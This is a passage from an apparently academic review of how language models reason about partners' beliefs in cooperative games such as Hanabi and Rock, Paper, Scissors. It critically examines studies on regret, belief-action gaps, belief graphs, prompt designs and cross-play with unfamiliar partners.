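In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what another player will do, from functional theory of mind, which is responding well to that player. They argue that most tests of language models measure only prediction. Testers can usually assume that a person who predicts someone's behaviour will also use the prediction, but they can't assume this of a language model.

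To measure literal theory of mind, the researchers count how many of the partner's moves a model predicts correctly. For functional theory of mind, they calculate the model's regret:

regret = Σ (r\*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is what the model earned in round t, and r\*ₜ is what the best possible response to this partner would have earned.

Their simplest example is 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent who always makes the same choice. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always chooses Rock, a player who always answers with Paper earns 1 point per round. A player who chooses at random averages 0, a regret of 1 per round. The researchers also calculated the regret each model would have had if it had always played the move that beats the one it predicted.

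| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 70B predicted almost every move but still played about as badly as a random player. The DeepSeek model, a smaller reasoning model, played as well as the learning program even though its predictions were often wrong. It did much worse against an opponent who reacted to its moves, with a regret of 0.91 per round.

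The 97% may overstate what the models understood. The researchers got these predictions by having the models continue a transcript of the earlier rounds, and after 50 rounds of "Rock", another "Rock" is an easy continuation. When they asked Mixtral for its prediction in a question-and-answer format, its accuracy fell to 60%, so how much a model seems to know about its partner depends on the prompt format.

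Another of their experiments avoids this problem by telling Llama 3 70B, in the prompt, which move the other player was about to make. Its regret was still 0.24 per round, three times that of the learning program, which had to work out the opponent's habit for itself. In a cooperative game where both players score only if they choose the same option, the model lost 1.3 of the 8.5 points per round that a perfect response earns on average. These losses can't come from misjudging the other player. Riemer and colleagues suspect that the models had difficulty reasoning over the long record of earlier rounds. Most of the models they tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the sizes of these gaps are weak evidence about current models.

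### Applying regret to Hanabi

Riemer and colleagues also explain how to apply the distinction to Hanabi, though they did not test it there. They would measure literal theory of mind by the accuracy of players' beliefs about their own cards, since players form these beliefs partly by interpreting what others do. They would measure functional theory of mind by the regret in the team's final score.

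Both measures depend on more than theory of mind. Ben can learn a lot about his cards by remembering hints and counting the cards he sees, without considering anyone's intentions. The regret in the final score covers everything that can go wrong in a game, including lost notes, forgotten rules and poor strategy.

Regret is also hard to calculate in Hanabi, because nobody knows the best score a player could reach with a given partner. Riemer and colleagues suggest using the score itself when this happens, since it differs from regret only by a constant. But the constant depends on the partner, and in self-play every model has a different partner. Suppose one model scores 15 with a copy of itself, and an ideal player in its seat would have scored 19. A second model scores 13, and an ideal player would have scored 14. The second model scores lower but responds better to its partner. To compare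 models by score, researchers would have to give them all the same partner and the same deals.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can separate bad beliefs from bad choices within a single decision. Suppose Ben is 70% sure that his card is playable. A successful play gains 1 point, a misplay loses the equivalent of 1 point, and a hint to Anna is worth 0.2. Playing the card is then worth 0.4 on average, so it is the better move. If Ben knew what the card was, he would play it if it was playable and give the hint if it wasn't, for an average of 0.76.

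| | Ben plays the card | Ben gives the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the move | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Loss from choosing a worse move than his belief supports | 0 | 0.20 |
| Loss from not knowing the card | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Total expected loss | 0.36 | 0.56 |

Okcu and colleagues call the loss from choosing a move worse than the best one available the belief-action gap. If playing the card is the best choice Ben can make, his gap is zero even if the card doesn't fit and the team loses a life. In a count of misplays, the same move would be counted as an error.

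One study tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, in a small maze with a key and a locked door. It estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from its moves. Reasoning before each move reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27, so the model made better use of its information, even though the beliefs about its position that could be read from the model became less precise. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but still moved that way.

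These figures are rough, because the estimated preferences correctly predicted only 45% of the moves the model made after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four directions. The maze contains no other players, so the study shows that a belief-action gap can occur without social reasoning, but it does not measure the size of that gap in Hanabi.

### CoordinationQA

*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to separating what a model knows from what it chooses to do in Hanabi itself. Its CoordinationQA benchmark has 66 game positions: 28 from Hanabi, 25 from Overcooked (a video game in which two cooks prepare soup together) and 13 from two chase games. For each position, the model answers three multiple-choice questions, about the environment, the partner's intentions or needs, and the best next move.

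The best model, GPT-4-turbo, answered more than 80% of the environment questions correctly. It and GPT-4o also did well on the questions about the partner. But no model reached 40% accuracy on questions about the best next move, and some open-weight models did worse than random guessing. These figures combine results from all four games, and the models date from 2023 and 2024, before reasoning models became common.

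In a sample position from the Hanabi prompts, the model plays Alice, who has one hint token, and the team has one life left. Bob holds a green 2, which fits on the green stack, but he knows only that the card is green or white and that its rank is 1, 2 or 4. If Alice says "2", the hint applies only to this card. Bob can then work out that it is a green 2 or a white 2, and he can play it safely because both are playable. If she says "green", the hint applies to three cards and leaves him unsure which to play. To find the right hint, the model must consider Bob's cards, the stacks and what Bob knows, then choose from 16 legal moves.

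Accuracy drops partly because there are more options to choose from. The published environment questions have three or five possible answers, so a random guess is right at least 20% of the time, compared with 6% for a guess among 16 moves. The difference between 80% and 40% is therefore a poor measure of how much harder choosing a move is than understanding a position.

A model may also be able to answer a question about its partner correctly with little thought about the partner. One sample question asks what Alice can infer from Bob's previous action, but the prompt doesn't say what that action was. The prompt does say that Alice's fifth card is a white 5 and that the white stack is at 4, so she can get the obvious answer, "I should play" this card, from her own cards and the stack. If many of the Hanabi questions are like this, the benchmark tests card knowledge, although it is presented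 as a test of theory of mind.

Agashe and colleagues also found that models that did better on the environment and partner questions scored higher in full games of Hanabi. But the comparison includes only four models, whose average scores ranged from 0.3 to 13.3. With four data points, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Some models may also have done better on both the questions and the games simply because they were more capable overall.

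### Errors in choosing a move

Ramesh and colleagues describe many of the bad moves they saw in their games but don't say how often each occurred. One way to sort these moves is by whether a model would still make them if it knew exactly what its partners knew and intended. If it would, the error concerns the rules or planning.

| What models did | Kind of error |
|---|---|
| Played a green 5 when the green stack was at 2 | Rules |
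| Named a move that wasn't available | Rules |
| Gave hints when they had a clear play | Planning |
| Played or discarded at random once the hint tokens ran out | Planning |
| Played cards they knew little about | Planning |
| Discarded cards unnecessarily | Planning |
| Rated another move above the one they chose | Planning |
| Repeated hints although the prompt listed what partners knew | Other minds, or misreading the prompt |

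The model that played the green 5 explained that this would increase the score by three. Raising the green stack from 2 to 5 would add three points if the rules allowed it, but the prompt explicitly said that players must build the stacks in order. The model lost a life even though it knew which card it held and what a higher stack was worth.

Agashe and colleagues found that models had trouble with the same rule. The models often failed to work out the next playable card of each colour from the stacks, so the prompt lists those cards. A model that can't tell which cards are playable will choose bad hints as well as bad plays, however well it understands its partner.

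Mistral Medium 3 gave hints instead of making clear plays, then played or discarded at random once it had no hint tokens left. Giving a hint first is sometimes right, for example to save a card that a partner is about to discard, but doing so habitually uses up tokens while playable cards stay in the player's hand. Random plays are worse because 35 of the 50 cards can't be played at the start of a game, so a blind play fails 70% of the time. At that rate, a team would lose its third life after about four blind plays on average, which may help explain why the model's games were so short.

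Mistral Medium 3 improved considerably with the Sherlock prompt, so Ramesh and colleagues concluded that it had lacked knowledge of Hanabi. Their explanation is plausible, but Sherlock adds several kinds of help at once, so the improvement doesn't show which of them the model needed.

How a prompt presents the task can also change a model's strategy. With the Watson prompt, o4-mini discarded only when the team had no hint tokens, but it discarded more often with the Sherlock prompt. Models without reasoning training generally followed a simple instruction such as "always play the safe move", but many became confused when they also had to calculate probabilities. Each model played with copies of itself under both prompts, so a change in its partners' ability to reason about minds is unlikely to explain the change in strategy.

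When a model rates one move highest and chooses another, it may have corrected a hasty rating rather than failed to act on its own judgement. In the Sherlock setting, models write their ratings before their reasons, so more careful reasoning can lead a model to a better move than the one it rated highest. However, Ramesh and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 sometimes rated moves wrongly and that these ratings misled it afterwards. They suggest having models reason before they rate. To tell whether a mismatch is an error, researchers would have to check which of the two moves was better.

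A single bad move can also combine several kinds of error. Qwen3-4B's useless opening hint about two 3s came from misunderstanding both the rules and what its partner could see. Before choosing that hint, which it rated 0, the model had decided to discard, which isn't legal when the team has all eight hint tokens. The game log records only the hint, so we couldn't distinguish these errors without the model's written reasoning.

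### What a low score says about theory of mind

Researchers sometimes infer too much about a model's theory of mind from its bad moves. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o-mini could choose suitable actions in simulated everyday situations that depended on what others believed. The model chose badly on both first-order and second-order tasks, with no significant difference between them, and the paper presents this as a sign that it lacks abilities like theory of mind. But second-order tasks are usually harder, so similarly poor results on both would also fit a failure at a step they share, such as turning an interpretation into an action.

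A low Hanabi score is weaker evidence of poor theory of mind if models with good theory of mind often score low for other reasons. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that a model has good theory of mind, and that a model without it would score low 90% of the time. If a model with it would score low 60% of the time because of rule and planning errors, a low score reduces the 50% only to 40%. If a model with it would score low just 10% of the time, a low score reduces the 50% to 10%. These percentages are invented, but the same reasoning applies to Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Medium 3. Both made basic mistakes that would ruin a game with any partner, so their low scores are weak evidence about their theory of mind.

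The shortfall of the best reasoning models is more informative because they know the rules and usually play sensibly. Ramesh and colleagues take it as initial evidence that language models lag behind humans "at tasks requiring theory of mind". The evidence supports the claim that the models lag at such a task, but it doesn't establish that weak theory of mind is the reason, since they also make tracking errors and may not share conventions.

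*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three reasons why a model might predict others well but act badly. It may lack the ability, have it but not use it without prompting, or form the right beliefs without connecting them to its choice of action. Riemer and colleagues' results suggest that prompting alone is not enough. When Mixtral had to predict its opponent's move in Rock, Paper, Scissors before choosing its own, its regret per round fell from 0.88 to 0.64. But 92% of these predictions were correct, and acting on them would have reduced its regret to 0.12.

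According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the decisive experiment would be to change a model's internal representation of a belief during a game such as Hanabi and see whether its move changes. If it did, that would show that the model uses the belief. An unchanged move would be harder to interpret, because the researchers might have altered a copy of the information that the model doesn't use. In the maze study, Okcu and colleagues could redirect the model by inserting reasoning from another decision, but editing its internal activity had only a limited effect.

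A simpler experiment would let every player see their own cards. Hints would then be unnecessary, and any points a model lost compared with a good program on the same deals would come from mistakes in applying the rules or planning. If the model played well with open cards but badly with hidden ones, researchers could next supply an accurate record of what each player knows and tell all players which conventions to use. Any points the model still lost would be much better evidence that it struggles to interpret its partners or predict how they will interpret a hint.

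## What happens when beliefs are written out in the prompt

Researchers have tried to improve models' play by putting beliefs into words before each move. Suppose Anna has just said "red" and pointed to Ben's second card. Agashe and colleagues would ask the model playing Ben to explain why Anna gave that hint before it chooses a move. Ramesh and colleagues would give the model the belief states for all the cards in their Sherlock prompt. Sun and colleagues would have a program work out which moves make sense given everyone's beliefs and let the model choose only from those.

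Each kind of help suits a different weakness. If a model lacks information about earlier hints, a belief state should help. If it has the information but can't work out what follows from it, it needs a program to do that. If it can keep track of the hints and reason from them but doesn't do so unprompted, asking the right question should be enough. A higher score can show which weakness a model had only if the researchers changed nothing else at the same time, but they usually made other changes too.

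### Asking for an interpretation first

Agashe and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo, a non-reasoning model, play two-player games with a copy of itself. The prompt contained a belief state for every card in both hands and listed the next playable card of each colour. The researchers then added two steps.

| Version of the agent | Average score out of 25 | Games in which the team lost all three lives |
|---|---|---|
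| Chooses a move directly | 4.33 | All |
| Also checks the move | 10.33 | None |
| Also interprets the partner before choosing | 13.33 | None |

Belief states alone did not stop the model from losing every game. (The prompt's rules give such a team 0 points, but the researchers counted the cards on the stacks.)

After the model chooses a move, the checking step uses a second prompt to have it judge whether the move follows the rules and is safe, meaning it won't end the game immediately. This step added six points, twice as many as the interpretation step, even though it includes no question about the partner. It probably helped mainly by preventing the last fatal misplay, so the team could keep scoring until the deck ran out.

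The interpretation step gives the model the role of a "Theory of Mind inference agent" and shows it the partner's last move and the position after it. The model has to explain the move, including the partner's intention and any implicit message. It also has to suggest which colour or rank to reveal to the partner, given what the partner already knows.

This step also suggests a hint, and it may be the only place where the model learns what its partner just did. In the published example of the main prompt, the model sees a list of its own earlier moves but not its partner's. If it doesn't know the partner's last move, it can't consider the reason for it. The suggested hint could also raise the score even if the model's explanation of its partner's move was wrong. To measure the effect of interpretation alone, researchers would have to show every version of the agent the partner's last move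 and leave out the hint suggestion.

The number of games is also very small. Agashe and colleagues don't report the number for this comparison, but they used three games per pairing in another, which would explain why all three averages end in a third. If the reported margins of error are standard errors, the team scored 12, 13 and 15 with the interpretation step and 9, 10 and 12 without it. A t-test on these scores gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the three-point gain could be chance. The six-point gain from checking is more convincing, with a p-value below 0.01.

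### Would extra computation do as much?

Each added step also lets the model reason more about the position. Agashe and colleagues didn't test whether an extra step with no question about the partner would have helped as much.

Ramesh and colleagues tested a method closer to adding computation alone. On each turn, Grok-3-mini answered the same prompt five times, then read its answers and chose the best move. With the Watson prompt, this raised the model's score by about 1.5 points on average, although not in two-player games. With the Sherlock prompt, it added only 0.1 points over 40 games, because the model tended to choose nearly the same move each time.

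If GPT-4-turbo benefited from extra computation as much as Grok-3-mini did with Watson, half of the gain that Agashe and colleagues found from interpretation could therefore come from that computation. But Grok-3-mini is a reasoning model that already writes a long chain of thought before it answers, while the prompt for GPT-4-turbo asks for only a brief explanation, so GPT-4-turbo might benefit more from a second attempt. A proper control would have GPT-4-turbo describe the position in the same number of words without considering its partner.

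### Explicit beliefs in other cooperative games

The idea of writing beliefs down predates its use in Hanabi. In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (2023), Li, Chong and colleagues studied a cooperative text game in which models lost track of the state of the task. Keeping an explicit record of beliefs improved both their play and their inferences about teammates. In *Evaluating and Enhancing LLMs Agent based on Theory of Mind in Guandan* (2024), Yim and colleagues had models reason about the other players in Guandan, a Chinese card game for two teams of two. This improved their results, though they remained weaker than specialised agents. Agashe and colleagues also tried their interpretation step in a game where two players escape from a pursuer. In three trials of each of two scenarios, GPT-4-turbo succeeded five times out of six (83%) with the step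 and three times out of six (50%) without it.

### From Watson to Sherlock

The comparison between the Watson and Sherlock prompts covers many more games, 40 per model with each prompt. Most reasoning models did better with Sherlock, while every non-reasoning model except Mistral Medium 3 did worse.

| Model | Reasoning model | Average change with Sherlock |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini | Yes | +2.7 |
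| o4-mini | Yes | +0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | No | −2.4 |
| Grok-3 | No | −3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | −4.1 |

Even among reasoning models, the gains differed. With four or five players, o4-mini did worse with Sherlock than with Watson.

These changes don't measure the effect of belief states alone, because Sherlock also adds advice and instructions. A model may gain from the advice and ignore the belief states, or lose points because it can't follow all the instructions at once. Ramesh and colleagues favour the second explanation for the non-reasoning models. Outside the GPT-4.1 family, most of these models also played much shorter games with Sherlock, which suggests they ran out of lives sooner.

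In one published example, the team has two lives and no hint tokens, and the yellow stack is at 2. The prompt identifies the model's first card as a yellow 5. The model plays it and rates the move 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. It writes that the next yellow card should be a 3, but that playing a higher card "might be safe" in some situations. The team loses a life and its only yellow 5, so the yellow stack can never pass 4.

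The model knew what this card was and which card the stack needed. It also wrote that its partner's green 1 was playable on a green stack already at 1. A better belief state would not have prevented either mistake. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the misplay to the advice to save 5s, which they think overrode the model's judgement. Playing the card is a strange way to follow that advice, since the model could have saved it by keeping it.

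Another possible explanation is the order of the answer. With Sherlock, the model has to rate the moves before giving reasons, while the published Watson response gives its reasoning first. A reasoning model has already worked through the position before it answers, but a non-reasoning model has to rate the moves immediately. In this example, the model rated the yellow 5 highly and then came up with a reason to play it.

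Ramesh and colleagues expect that asking for reasons first would bring these models back to their Watson scores. If so, the belief states neither helped nor harmed them. The researchers could test this by rerunning Sherlock with only the order changed.

### Which part of the prompt helped?

Ramesh and colleagues compared Watson with the SPIN-Bench prompt on one five-player deal (see the section on scores). In the same test, Grok-3-mini also played the deal ten times with each of three other prompts.

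| Prompt | Average score out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Watson | 12.2 |
| SPIN-Bench | 14.5 |
| SPIN-Bench without the lists of possible cards | 15.4 |
| SPIN-Bench without those lists or the discard pile | About 14.2 |
| Sherlock | 16.1 |

Removing the lists of possible cards raised the average score by 0.9 points. The researchers had expected the lists to help and concluded that the model wasn't using them effectively. Even without the lists and the discard pile, the model scored two points higher than with Watson, so most of the SPIN-Bench prompt's advantage over Watson must come from something else, probably the rules and strategy advice.

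The lists may add little because much of what they contain rarely changes a decision. Without them, the prompt still includes the colour or rank that a hint gave directly and lacks only the negative information. Suppose all the stacks are empty, so only 1s are playable, and a red hint did not touch one of Ben's cards. Ignoring the cards he can see, the chance that this card is playable was 30% before the hint (15 of 50 cards) and is still 30% after it (12 of 40). Ruling out red therefore gives Ben no new reason to play or keep the card.

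Negative information can matter more late in the game, when it may leave only one or two possibilities. But in a five-player game, the model has to read lists for 20 cards to find the few that matter. Removing the lists may make the important facts easier to notice.

The gain of 0.9 is too small to show that the lists do harm. If scores on this deal vary with a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two averages of ten games has a standard error of 0.9. All the games also used the same deal, so even with many more runs, the result might not hold for other deals.

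Sherlock includes the lists again and asks the model to calculate probabilities from them. It scores 0.7 points higher than the SPIN-Bench prompt without the lists. The gain may come from the lists, now that the model has to use them, or from the request for probabilities alone. Researchers would need to test Sherlock without the lists to find out.

### Belief graphs as text

Sun and colleagues went further and wrote out what each player thinks the others know. In their belief graph, a link from Ben to Anna represents what Ben thinks Anna believes about her cards, and a deeper link represents what Ben thinks Anna believes he knows. They turned this graph into text and tested it on the six short scenarios described in the section on giving hints.

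The effect was clearest in the finesse scenario, where the model should wait instead of playing the card a partner has pointed out. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the weaker of the two Gemini models, answered correctly in 80% of trials with a correct graph and 10% without one. In the scenario about saving a critical card, it scored 90% with or without the graph.

The researchers report 20 trials for each of these conditions, and the difference between 80% and 10% is far too large to be due to chance. An outdated graph led to 12.5% correct answers and a false one to 4.2%. Neither percentage is possible with 20 trials, so the actual number of trials must have been different.

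The correct graph's summary includes the sentence "Do not play card 3", and not playing the hinted card is essentially the answer in this scenario. The model could therefore get it right by following this instruction, without understanding anything about its partners' beliefs. The false graph's text described the green card as immediately playable, and the model cited the graph and played the card, which also suggests that it was following the text.

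Sun and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but their control concerns shortlists of moves, so it can't show why the text worked. They would need to test the beliefs and the instruction in separate prompts. If the instruction alone raised the score to 80%, there would be no evidence that the model had used the rest of the graph.

The stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, stayed at about 20% on the finesse with any version of the graph. Sun and colleagues conclude that strong models don't need such graphs because they can work around them. That conclusion fits the five easy scenarios, where the model was already close to 100%, but not the finesse, where it needed help and didn't benefit from the graph.

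### Letting a program choose the shortlist

Sun and colleagues then gave the graph a larger role. A planning program simulates how each possible move would change the players' beliefs, scores the results, and gives the model a ranked shortlist of three, from which it must choose. In a published finesse example, "wait" scores +0.95, "discard" +0.10 and "play" −0.40.

With this shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly in every trial across all six scenarios, including the finesse. With a random shortlist and no reasons, it was right in 67% of trials overall and never on the finesse. If the researchers divided the 60 trials evenly, each condition had only five finesse trials, and the number of correct answers rose from zero to five. That difference is still unlikely to be chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.008).

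But the shortlist solves most of the problem for the model. A simple program that always took the highest-ranked move would also have scored 100%. The result shows that the planner could solve these scenarios and that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed it, not that the model understood the finesse any better.

The comparison with random shortlists doesn't settle this either, because the model couldn't answer correctly if a shortlist left out "wait". A better test would always include the correct move but shuffle the three options and remove their scores. Sun and colleagues also note that they never used another language model as the planner, so they can't distinguish the benefit of the belief graph from the benefit of planning in several stages.

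Even with a correct shortlist, Qwen3-235B still failed the finesse when it didn't use a chain of thought. Llama 3.1 70B improved only slightly with a shortlist, from 86.7% to 96.7% accuracy over all six scenarios. These percentages are consistent with 26 and 29 correct answers out of 30. If those are the counts, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.35).

### Advice that the model can reject

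In a third version, the prompt includes the shortlist, but the model may choose any legal move. Sun and colleagues tested this on the finesse with 20 trials per model. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite followed the correct advice every time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed it 95% of the time. Llama 70B rejected it in 90% of trials. In the response quoted earlier, Llama 70B first wrote that waiting might be appropriate, but then took Alice's green hint as a signal to play.

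Llama answered correctly in all 20 trials without the shortlist and in all 20 where it had to choose from the shortlist. Correct advice therefore seems to have made its answers much worse, though the prompt without the shortlist may have included the belief graph as text (see the section on giving hints). If so, the researchers replaced a direct instruction not to play card 3 with a list of scored options, and Llama followed the instruction but not the scores.

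They suggest that the model families respond differently because their developers train them differently to defer to tools. The experiment can't confirm this, because Llama and Gemini also differ in size, training data and general ability. Llama's written response supports a simpler explanation, which is that Llama already had a fixed interpretation of colour hints and a number beside "wait" gave it no reason to interpret them differently.

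The researchers tried four ways of presenting the advice, with five trials each.

| How the shortlist presented the advice | Trials in which Llama rejected it |
|---|---|
| Short labels and scores | 4 of 5 |
| Larger differences between the scores | 4 of 5 |
| "Play" explicitly marked as not recommended | 5 of 5 |
| Several sentences explaining why to wait | 2 of 5 |

The explanation covered the finesse, why Alice's hint referred to a later play, and why playing now would lose a life. It could have corrected Llama's interpretation of the hint, which larger scores could not do. But the difference between four and two rejections is not significant (p = 0.52), and Sun and colleagues recommend at least 50 trials before relying on it.

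They also compare the "not recommended" label to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, because the label draws attention to the forbidden move. The version with this label had only one more rejection than the ordinary shortlist, so the experiment provides almost no evidence for this effect.

### When the graph is wrong

A model that relies on a belief graph may also rely on a false one. In a separate test of the finesse, Llama 70B answered correctly in all ten trials with a correct graph, six of ten with no graph, and four of ten with a misleading graph stating that no finesse was active.

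Sun and colleagues conclude that the misleading graph was worse than no graph, citing a p-value of 0.011. However, their statistical summary gives this value for the comparison between the correct graph (ten correct answers) and the misleading graph (four). For no graph (six correct answers) against the misleading graph, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.66. The experiment shows that the content of the graph affects Llama's answer, but not that a misleading graph is worse than none.

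A wrong graph could still be dangerous in a real game. In the published response to the misleading graph, Llama cites the graph and plays the card. The outdated graph is the more realistic risk, because a program would produce one if it missed a hint or failed to shift a hand after a discard. Models that keep their own records can make the same errors, as the Mycroft games showed. A program applies its rules more consistently, but this means a faulty rule can cause errors on every turn.

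### Little improvement in full games

The large effects on the finesse did not appear in complete games. Llama 70B averaged 4.5 points out of 25 in ten games with a belief graph and 3.4 in ten games without one, a difference that is not significant (p = 0.16). Games with the graph lasted longer, 36.7 turns on average compared with 22.8, which Sun and colleagues attribute to fewer reckless plays. But the team scored slightly fewer points per turn with the graph.

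A planner also made little difference. In a mixed set of games with Llama 70B and Gemini Flash, teams whose prompts had no transcript averaged 4.2 points without the planner and 4.5 with it. A finesse is only one kind of situation in a game, and these teams were failing at much more basic tasks.

Sun and colleagues also tested the graph and planner separately, playing five games with Gemini Flash for each combination. The average score was 1.2 points with neither component, 0.6 with either one alone, and 1.2 with both. They argue that the two components depend on each other, but using both scored no better than using neither, and the 0.6-point difference is only about one card every two games.

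Deeper graphs did not help either. The researchers varied the depth of the graph in ten games per condition with Gemini Flash.

| What the graph contains | Three players | Five players |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| A player's own cards | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Also what partners know | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Also what partners think the player knows | Not tested | 1.7 |
| False information | Not reported | 1.9 |

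With five players, a graph that included second-order beliefs lowered the score by 1.6 points (p = 0.029). Sun and colleagues infer that the depth of the graph should match the number of players. But a false graph did about as well as the deeper correct graphs, so the model may instead have lost points because it had more text to read, whatever the text contained. The researchers tried shorter graphs to test the effect of length, but the results were inconclusive. They also did not correct for making several comparisons, so one or two of the apparent effects could be due to chance.

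### Missing information, missing computation or unused ability

The best evidence that models lack information comes from a smaller experiment by Sun and colleagues. They gave Llama 70B and Gemini Flash facts about discarded cards either in a summary or spread over 15 turns of history. Adding a belief graph raised accuracy from 70% to 100% when the facts were spread out, but only from 90% to 100% when they were summarized. The models could mostly use the facts once they were collected, so the graph helped mainly by collecting them.

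This also helps explain why including belief states in a prompt only sometimes helps. If the prompt already contains what partners have learned from hints and what they have just done, a long list of each card's remaining possible identities may add little.

It is harder to show that a prompt elicits too little computation, because researchers usually add information or advice when they ask for more. The repeated sampling by Ramesh and colleagues offers a partial test. On the single five-player deal, Grok-3-mini's scores with the SPIN-Bench prompt approached its scores with the Sherlock prompt as it was allowed to compare more answers. The two prompts contain much the same information about the hands, but only Sherlock asks the model to calculate probabilities, and the extra attempts seem to have made up for that difference. Scores with the Watson prompt stayed more than 1.5 points behind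 on average, so extra attempts did not make up for the rules, advice and belief states that Watson leaves out.

The model that played the yellow 5 fits neither explanation well. It had correctly written down the card and the state of the stack, and comparing a 5 with a 3 takes almost no calculation, but it didn't use what it had written. The checking step could catch this kind of error, which may be why it helped GPT-4-turbo so much. The interpretation step might also bring out an ability the model already has, but it adds information too, so the three-point gain is weak evidence for that. Similarly, only part of Mixtral's gain in Rock, Paper, Scissors came from having to predict its opponent.

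Each of these explanations can be true of a different model. For Grok-3-mini, the results suggest that a prompt with the rules, the important facts and a request for probabilities provides most of the available benefit. GPT-4-turbo needed a more basic step, checking again whether its move was legal and safe. Llama 70B could choose the right move in the finesse, but a correct recommendation was not enough because the model also had a competing interpretation of the hint.

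Sun and colleagues predict that better models will stop needing belief graphs as text but will always benefit from programs that simulate the consequences of a move. Their results don't support a claim about all future models. The finesse in their scenario involves a few players and a short sequence of inferences, so a model that reasons for longer might simulate it without a program. They tested only four models, none newer than 2025. The planner's clear advantage came from one repeated scenario in which its shortlist ranked the right answer first.

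## Playing with unfamiliar partners

In nearly all the games described so far, a model played only with copies of itself. In cross-play, it loses the advantage of a familiar partner. Specialised agents with near-perfect scores in self-play often fail badly with a partner from a different training run, while language models' scores seem to drop much less. This could mean that language models adapt to their partners, but a player can also cope with unfamiliar partners without adapting.

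### How self-play produces private conventions

A private convention is a code that agents develop while training together and that nobody else knows. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, show how one arises in a small game. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can send a free signal by switching a light on or leaving it off, or she can pay 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. (Either player can also end the game early for a small reward.)

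Nothing connects the light to either animal. But if Alice happens to switch it on slightly more often for dogs early in training, Bob scores more by guessing "dog" when it is on, and Alice then has a reason to use it for dogs every time. The researchers trained ten pairs separately, and the light came to mean "dog" in some pairs and "cat" in others. When Alice from one pair played with Bob from another, they gained 10 points in about half the combinations and lost 10 in the rest, for an average of about zero.

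In self-play, Hanabi agents can develop codes that unfamiliar partners don't understand. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that means "play the first card from the left". *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) calls such codes "arbitrary handshakes". They raise the score in self-play because they add information to a hint's literal meaning, but a partner who doesn't know the code will look at the blue cards instead.

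The cost can be enormous. SAD, Hu and Foerster's Simplified Action Decoder, averages 23.97 points with itself. When Hu and colleagues paired SAD agents from separate training runs, the average fell to 2.52. (Lost games count as 0 here.)

### How off-belief learning avoids them

Off-belief learning prevents private codes by having an agent make different assumptions about the past and the future. The agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so it learns from a hint only what the rules guarantee. In the earlier example where the red stack is at 1 and Anna says "red", Ben would leave the chance that he holds a red 2 at 22%. But the agent assumes that its partner will play sensibly from now on, so it still gives useful hints and expects the partner to act on the facts they reveal.

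During training, the program samples a set of hidden cards that fits the literal information, simulates the next moves from there, and learns from the simulated result. This prevents the agents from developing a private code. In the game with the pet, Bob treats the light as random, so Alice gains nothing by using it. The agents learn to give up points to remove the barrier instead, and they earn 5 points with every partner. In theory, the method has only one solution, so separate training runs should all reach the same strategy.

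Researchers can then add implied content in steps. A level-1 agent treats past moves as random. A level-2 agent assumes a level-1 player made them, who would tend to point out useful cards, and so on for higher levels. The table shows average scores in two-player games. The last column is for games with a bot that imitates human players.

| Agent | With itself | With agents from other training runs | With the imitation bot |
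|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The SAD agents use a different network design, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference in cross-play is far too large for that to matter much. The level-1 score also shows how well a team can do with literal information alone. Level-1 agents knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played.

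### GPT-4-turbo with new partners

Agashe and colleagues paired GPT-4-turbo and SAD with off-belief-learning agents of levels 1 and 4.

| Player | With itself | With level 1 | With level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 13.66 ± 0.27 | 15.00 ± 2.94 | 12.00 ± 0.94 |
| SAD | 23.66 ± 0.54 | 11.33 ± 4.00 | 8.00 ± 0.47 |

The paper's text gives SAD's score when playing with itself as 22.00. The researchers conclude that GPT-4-turbo coordinates well with unseen partners, while SAD's performance drops sharply.

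Each average comes from only three games. If the margins are standard errors, GPT-4-turbo scored 10, 12 and 14 with the level-4 agent, and either 8, 17 and 20 or 10, 13 and 22 with the level-1 agent. With so wide a spread, the averages are little evidence of whether the level-1 partner helped or hurt. SAD's fall to 8.00 is much clearer and fits the results of the larger experiments by Hu and colleagues.

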